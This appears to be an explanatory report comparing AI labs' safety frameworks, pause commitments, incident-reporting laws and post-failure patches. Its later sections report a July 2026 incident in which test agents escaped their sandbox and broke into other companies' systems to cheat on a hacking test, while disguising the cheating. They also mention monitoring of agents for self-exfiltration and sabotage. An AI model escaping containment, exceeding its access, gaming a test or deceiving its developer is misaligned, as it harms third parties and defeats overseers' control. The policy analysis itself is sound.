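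Even the comparisons that remain valid cannot show that one company's failure improved another's models. To show this, testers would also need to track an equally difficult behavior that the scandal did not involve, as in the comparison of flattery tests with data-leak tests. Otherwise, a model may handle delusions better after a lawsuit only because it has improved overall.

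## Policies written in advance, compared with patches

A lab can also adopt a safeguard before any model has failed. Since 2023, leading AI companies have published rules for models that might escape human control, carry out major cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. No AI system had caused a disaster of that kind when the companies wrote the first of these documents, usually called safety frameworks. The frameworks are the industry's clearest examples of policies written in advance.

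### How a safety framework works

A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. If a model becomes able to do something dangerous, the company must protect it in a specified way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes OpenAI's rules for biological weapons, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's comparison of nine companies, describes how OpenAI applies them:

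1. OpenAI sets thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.
2. Staff run automated tests on each model. They can add deeper checks, such as attempts by experts to make the model misbehave.
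3. If a model has reached High, OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing it. If it has reached Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards even while it is still developing the model.
4. An internal committee reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can reject its advice.

A framework also needs a rule for changing it. Google DeepMind, for example, reviews its framework at least once a year.

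The thresholds are mostly stated in words rather than numbers, so an outsider can rarely tell which test result would oblige a company to act. Companies also disagree about how severe a harm must be for their policies to cover it. OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's definition of a catastrophic attack starts at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

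### How the frameworks spread

METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level.

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of their own, and four more joined later. They made a similar promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, and METR tallied what they contained.

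| Part of the policy | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A rule for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

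An outside organization proposed writing safety policies in advance, one lab tried it, and a summit of governments and companies made it a shared commitment. No single public failure started the practice. All twelve companies included oversight and updates in their policies, but four had no conditions for halting development, a weakness one would expect of a copied practice.

The frameworks took more than two years to reach twelve companies, whereas three labs were reporting on sycophancy within four months of OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback. But GovAI notes that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, which puts them on step 5 of the scale. No patch described so far has reached that step by itself.

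### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released on February 24, 2026. The policy has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. A board member wrote that the new system would be more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast," Semafor reported.

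The new version also added checks. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and about once a year an outside reviewer assesses whether the company has followed its own procedures. The board must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on a comparison with competitors.

Three other companies weakened their promises to pause, according to the institute's index. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards in light of the risks from other companies' models. If it does, it must acknowledge the change publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising and remain more protective than those companies. The reasoning appears to be that a strict safeguard achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Google DeepMind removed the force of its earlier pause commitments, and its chief executive has suggested that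 no company can slow down alone without regulators. The index also reports that Meta weakened its promise, but gives no reason.

Anthropic's argument depends on what competitors would do during a pause. If they carried on, dangerous models might arrive almost as soon, from companies with weaker safeguards. But a promise to stop only when others stop may never take effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind all support a pause in principle, but none has promised to go first. Their support depends on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms everyone can verify.

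Later events weaken the claim that a lab cannot stop training unless its competitors do too. Anthropic and OpenAI had both become unwilling to promise to pause alone, but their own failures in the incidents of summer 2026 led each to halt some of its training without any agreement that competitors would do the same. Most of those pauses lasted weeks, so they don't prove that a lab could sustain a long one.

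The institute's grades changed little between December 2025 and July 2026, and more of them fell than rose.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
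| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The grades average the opinions of seven reviewers, who worked mainly from public documents and decided for themselves how much weight to give each item. Some items measure agreement with the institute. One of the 37 is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, so the July grades don't reflect how labs responded to that summer's incidents.

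### What companies say about emergencies

The institute sent its survey to all nine companies in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in earlier years. The survey therefore has no answers from the company behind Grok's sexualized images, the previous winter's most widely reported failure.

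One question listed preparations a company might have made for an AI emergency. OpenAI replied that it could roll back to an earlier model worldwide, as it had done with GPT-4o, and that it had incorporated lessons from past incidents into its plans. Z.ai claimed all of the listed preparations, including a live drill within the past year and a tested ability to withdraw a model within 12 hours. However, Z.ai has published no safety framework, and the institute cannot verify what companies tell it. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies.

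Companies were also asked whether they had a written policy of notifying outside authorities if a model exceeded their own limit for unacceptable risk. OpenAI had none. Google DeepMind said it aimed to share relevant information with governments if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public. OpenAI also said that many of its own teams were already using its latest model before outside safety tests of it had finished.

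### Learning without publicity

Labs can also learn of each other's problems privately. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI take part. They may use what they receive only for safety and security, for instance to design a better test.

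The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, explains why the forum wants to keep information sharing between companies separate from legal reporting. Companies may be required to report serious incidents to a regulator, but they tell competitors about near misses voluntarily, and will say less if that could bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. The forum therefore recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other early warnings, and narrow definitions of what companies must report.

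This arrangement could provide the details that publicity often lacks. Airlines and banks seem to have learned from detailed accounts of what went wrong, and a lab may tell competitors in confidence what its lawyers would never let it publish. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. According to the forum, this helped members make their models safer.

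The forum named no company, incident or change, so outsiders cannot verify its claim. Secrecy also keeps customers, researchers and labs outside the forum, such as xAI, from learning from what happened. The agreement is also narrow. It covers hacking and biological weapons, but a lab's discovery that its chatbot was flirting with children would not clearly fit any of the three categories.

The events of July 2026 are a partial test of the agreement, which covers models' ability to act on their own. OpenAI had warning signs from late May. If it had alerted other members privately in June, Anthropic would presumably have searched its records sooner. But a confidential channel helps only with problems a company has recognized, and OpenAI's leaders had missed the significance of those signs, so they may not have known there was anything to share.

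### Legal duties to report incidents

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes its approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law does not say how strict the framework has to be. California Assembly staff wrote in their bill analysis that it simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

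Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

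Other labs learn little from these reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that telling the state about an incident is not the same as telling the public. The office reports to the legislature and the governor, but according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the statute requires it to omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

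The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and its code of practice sets out how signatories should do so. They have between two and 15 days to file a first report, depending on the incident's severity, and must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events and the root cause, which competitors would most need to know, but they go to the authorities, not to other companies.

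New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois has passed a similar law. The US federal government had no equivalent system when Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) described proposals for one. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database, said the government typically learns of AI failures from the media. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that broad requirements could produce a lot of useless information and expose companies to lawsuits. Jeanmarie thought such a system could instead reduce companies' legal risk, because a company that had studied reported incidents and acted on them could show a court that it had been careful.

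### Did anyone's rules cover July 2026?

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is a good test of foresight, because labs had worried about models that hack or evade control when they wrote their safety frameworks. California's law defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| What a developer must report | The July 2026 attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and this causes death or injury | No |
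| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm (the law's standard is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) | No |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

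A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. KQED reached the same conclusion, partly because the law excludes certain tests, but LawAI, a legal research institute, called the answer "far from clear." The doubt probably concerns deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but outside investigators concluded that the agents were also trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and it isn't clear that the test was designed to elicit that. If lawyers can't agree on whether the year's best-known AI incident was reportable, other companies will find it easier to decide that they don't have to report their own lesser-known incidents.

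OpenAI's own framework came closer, listing cybersecurity as one of its main dangers and requiring safeguards against misaligned models at the High level. In its survey response, completed before the attack, OpenAI explained that a model with strong hacking skills could be dangerous inside the company because it might copy itself out or sabotage research. It described software that monitored its internal coding agents for such behavior. But OpenAI was not running that kind of monitoring on the tests from which the agents escaped.

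The framework had therefore identified the danger but not where it would arise. A company can't apply a threshold without measuring what a model can do, and METR lists OpenAI among the seven companies whose policies aim to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. To get an accurate measurement, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The framework called for this sort of test, which made a weak enclosure dangerous, though it did not require OpenAI to use one.

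Other companies had similar gaps. Anthropic's compliance framework applied mainly to models it had released, and it was still developing procedures for some internal uses. Google DeepMind's framework covered high-risk internal use for some dangers, but Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May.

The failure then created pressure to change the law. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The law's author, Scott Wiener, told KQED in July that it was still strong. By September, he thought the governor should have signed an earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI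 safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November, Ziosi still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to achieve.

### Patches and policies side by side

Each row of the table gives one documented patch and one documented policy or precaution that came before any public failure.

| | After a failure | In advance |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o three days after releasing it | OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex crossed the framework's cybersecurity threshold without first causing a public scandal |
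| Breadth | X's restriction of January 2026 stopped Grok from putting people in bikinis but not in leotards | Google DeepMind's framework covers five broad dangers, from weapons to misaligned models, but not flattery |
| Durability | Microsoft began loosening Bing's limit on long chats within a week | Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months |
| Cost to users | Gemini made no pictures of people for about six months | Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, so most customers could not use it |
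| Verifiability | Reuters reporters retested Grok's image tool themselves | A watchdog compared OpenAI's conduct with its published framework, and OpenAI disputed the result |

Companies can patch a problem quickly once they notice it, but by then users have already encountered it. A company can act earlier by applying a framework written in advance. According to Fortune (2026), the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with that level of hacking skill. SB 53 requires companies to follow their frameworks, so the group was accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

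That dispute also shows why frameworks are hard to verify. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot still flatters people or a tool still undresses them, but to check a framework, an outsider has to know what the company's tests found, which safeguards it used internally and how it interprets the framework's wording. The index's reviewers complained that almost no company allowed a truly independent review of its safety tests. Anthropic's annual outside review is a step forward, though it examines whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

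Neither policies written in advance nor patches have clearly lasted longer. Anthropic removed its promise to pause but kept a commitment to maintain its existing protections against helping people make known biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Some patches have lasted too. After admitting in 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, OpenAI introduced tests in which a simulated user talks to the model about mental health or self-harm, and the conversation changes depending on the model's answers. OpenAI told the institute that these tests are now part of its standard pre-launch checks.

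In these examples, the safeguards that lasted did not require a company to stop selling or developing anything. A test before each launch takes some staff time and computing power, and filters for weapons questions affect few customers. A lab that promises to stop development could lose its place among the leaders, and four companies weakened such promises when competition grew. How long a rule lasts may therefore depend less on whether a company wrote it before or after a failure than on how much the company gives up to keep it.

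Neither approach is consistently less restrictive for users. Google's pause also blocked harmless pictures, and the public had to wait until June 2026 for Fable 5, a model similar to Mythos but with more safeguards. The index doesn't show whether a written threshold required Anthropic to restrict Mythos, so the company may have decided to do so at the time.

### What failures reveal and what attention misses

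The case for patching is that labs can learn from real failures what planners miss. METR found that the twelve policies most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Its list of common concerns does not include flattery or talk of suicide, although by 2026 families had filed a growing number of lawsuits over deaths they blamed on chatbots. One of the index's reviewers called the labs' focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)." A planner in 2023 could hardly have guessed that training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings would lead it to encourage delusions, or that models taking a hacking test would break into another company's systems to cheat on it.

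LawAI points out that real incidents also help resolve disagreements about facts and politics. After a model broke out of its test environment in July 2026, for example, it was harder to dismiss that risk as science fiction. Ziosi describes the dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in a bad rule if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait.

The case against patching is that attention goes to the most vivid harm, which need not be the worst. A picture of a named woman in a bikini makes a clearer news story than a missing experiment does. The index reports that no company had run trials on its flagship model to measure how much it helps people cause serious harm, for example by comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. One reviewer considered this a big gap, but it has never caused a scandal.

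Some harms also can't be reversed after the first failure. A company can withdraw a flattering chatbot within days, but a patch comes too late once someone has used a model's instructions for a biological weapon. For such dangers, even a poor policy written in advance may be better than an excellent patch. Most of the failures that have embarrassed AI companies, however, were reversible and hard to predict. For those, correcting the problem quickly and then adding a permanent test has worked better than the frameworks, which mostly did not mention them.

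Companies can combine policies written in advance with patches by revising a framework after a failure. xAI cited OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o when it explained why its own framework tests for sycophancy, and Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic's compliance framework lists investigations of serious incidents among its sources for identifying new risks, and Google DeepMind monitors incidents to improve its tools and policies. Both companies could use a competitor's failure in the same way, but those procedures don't require it.
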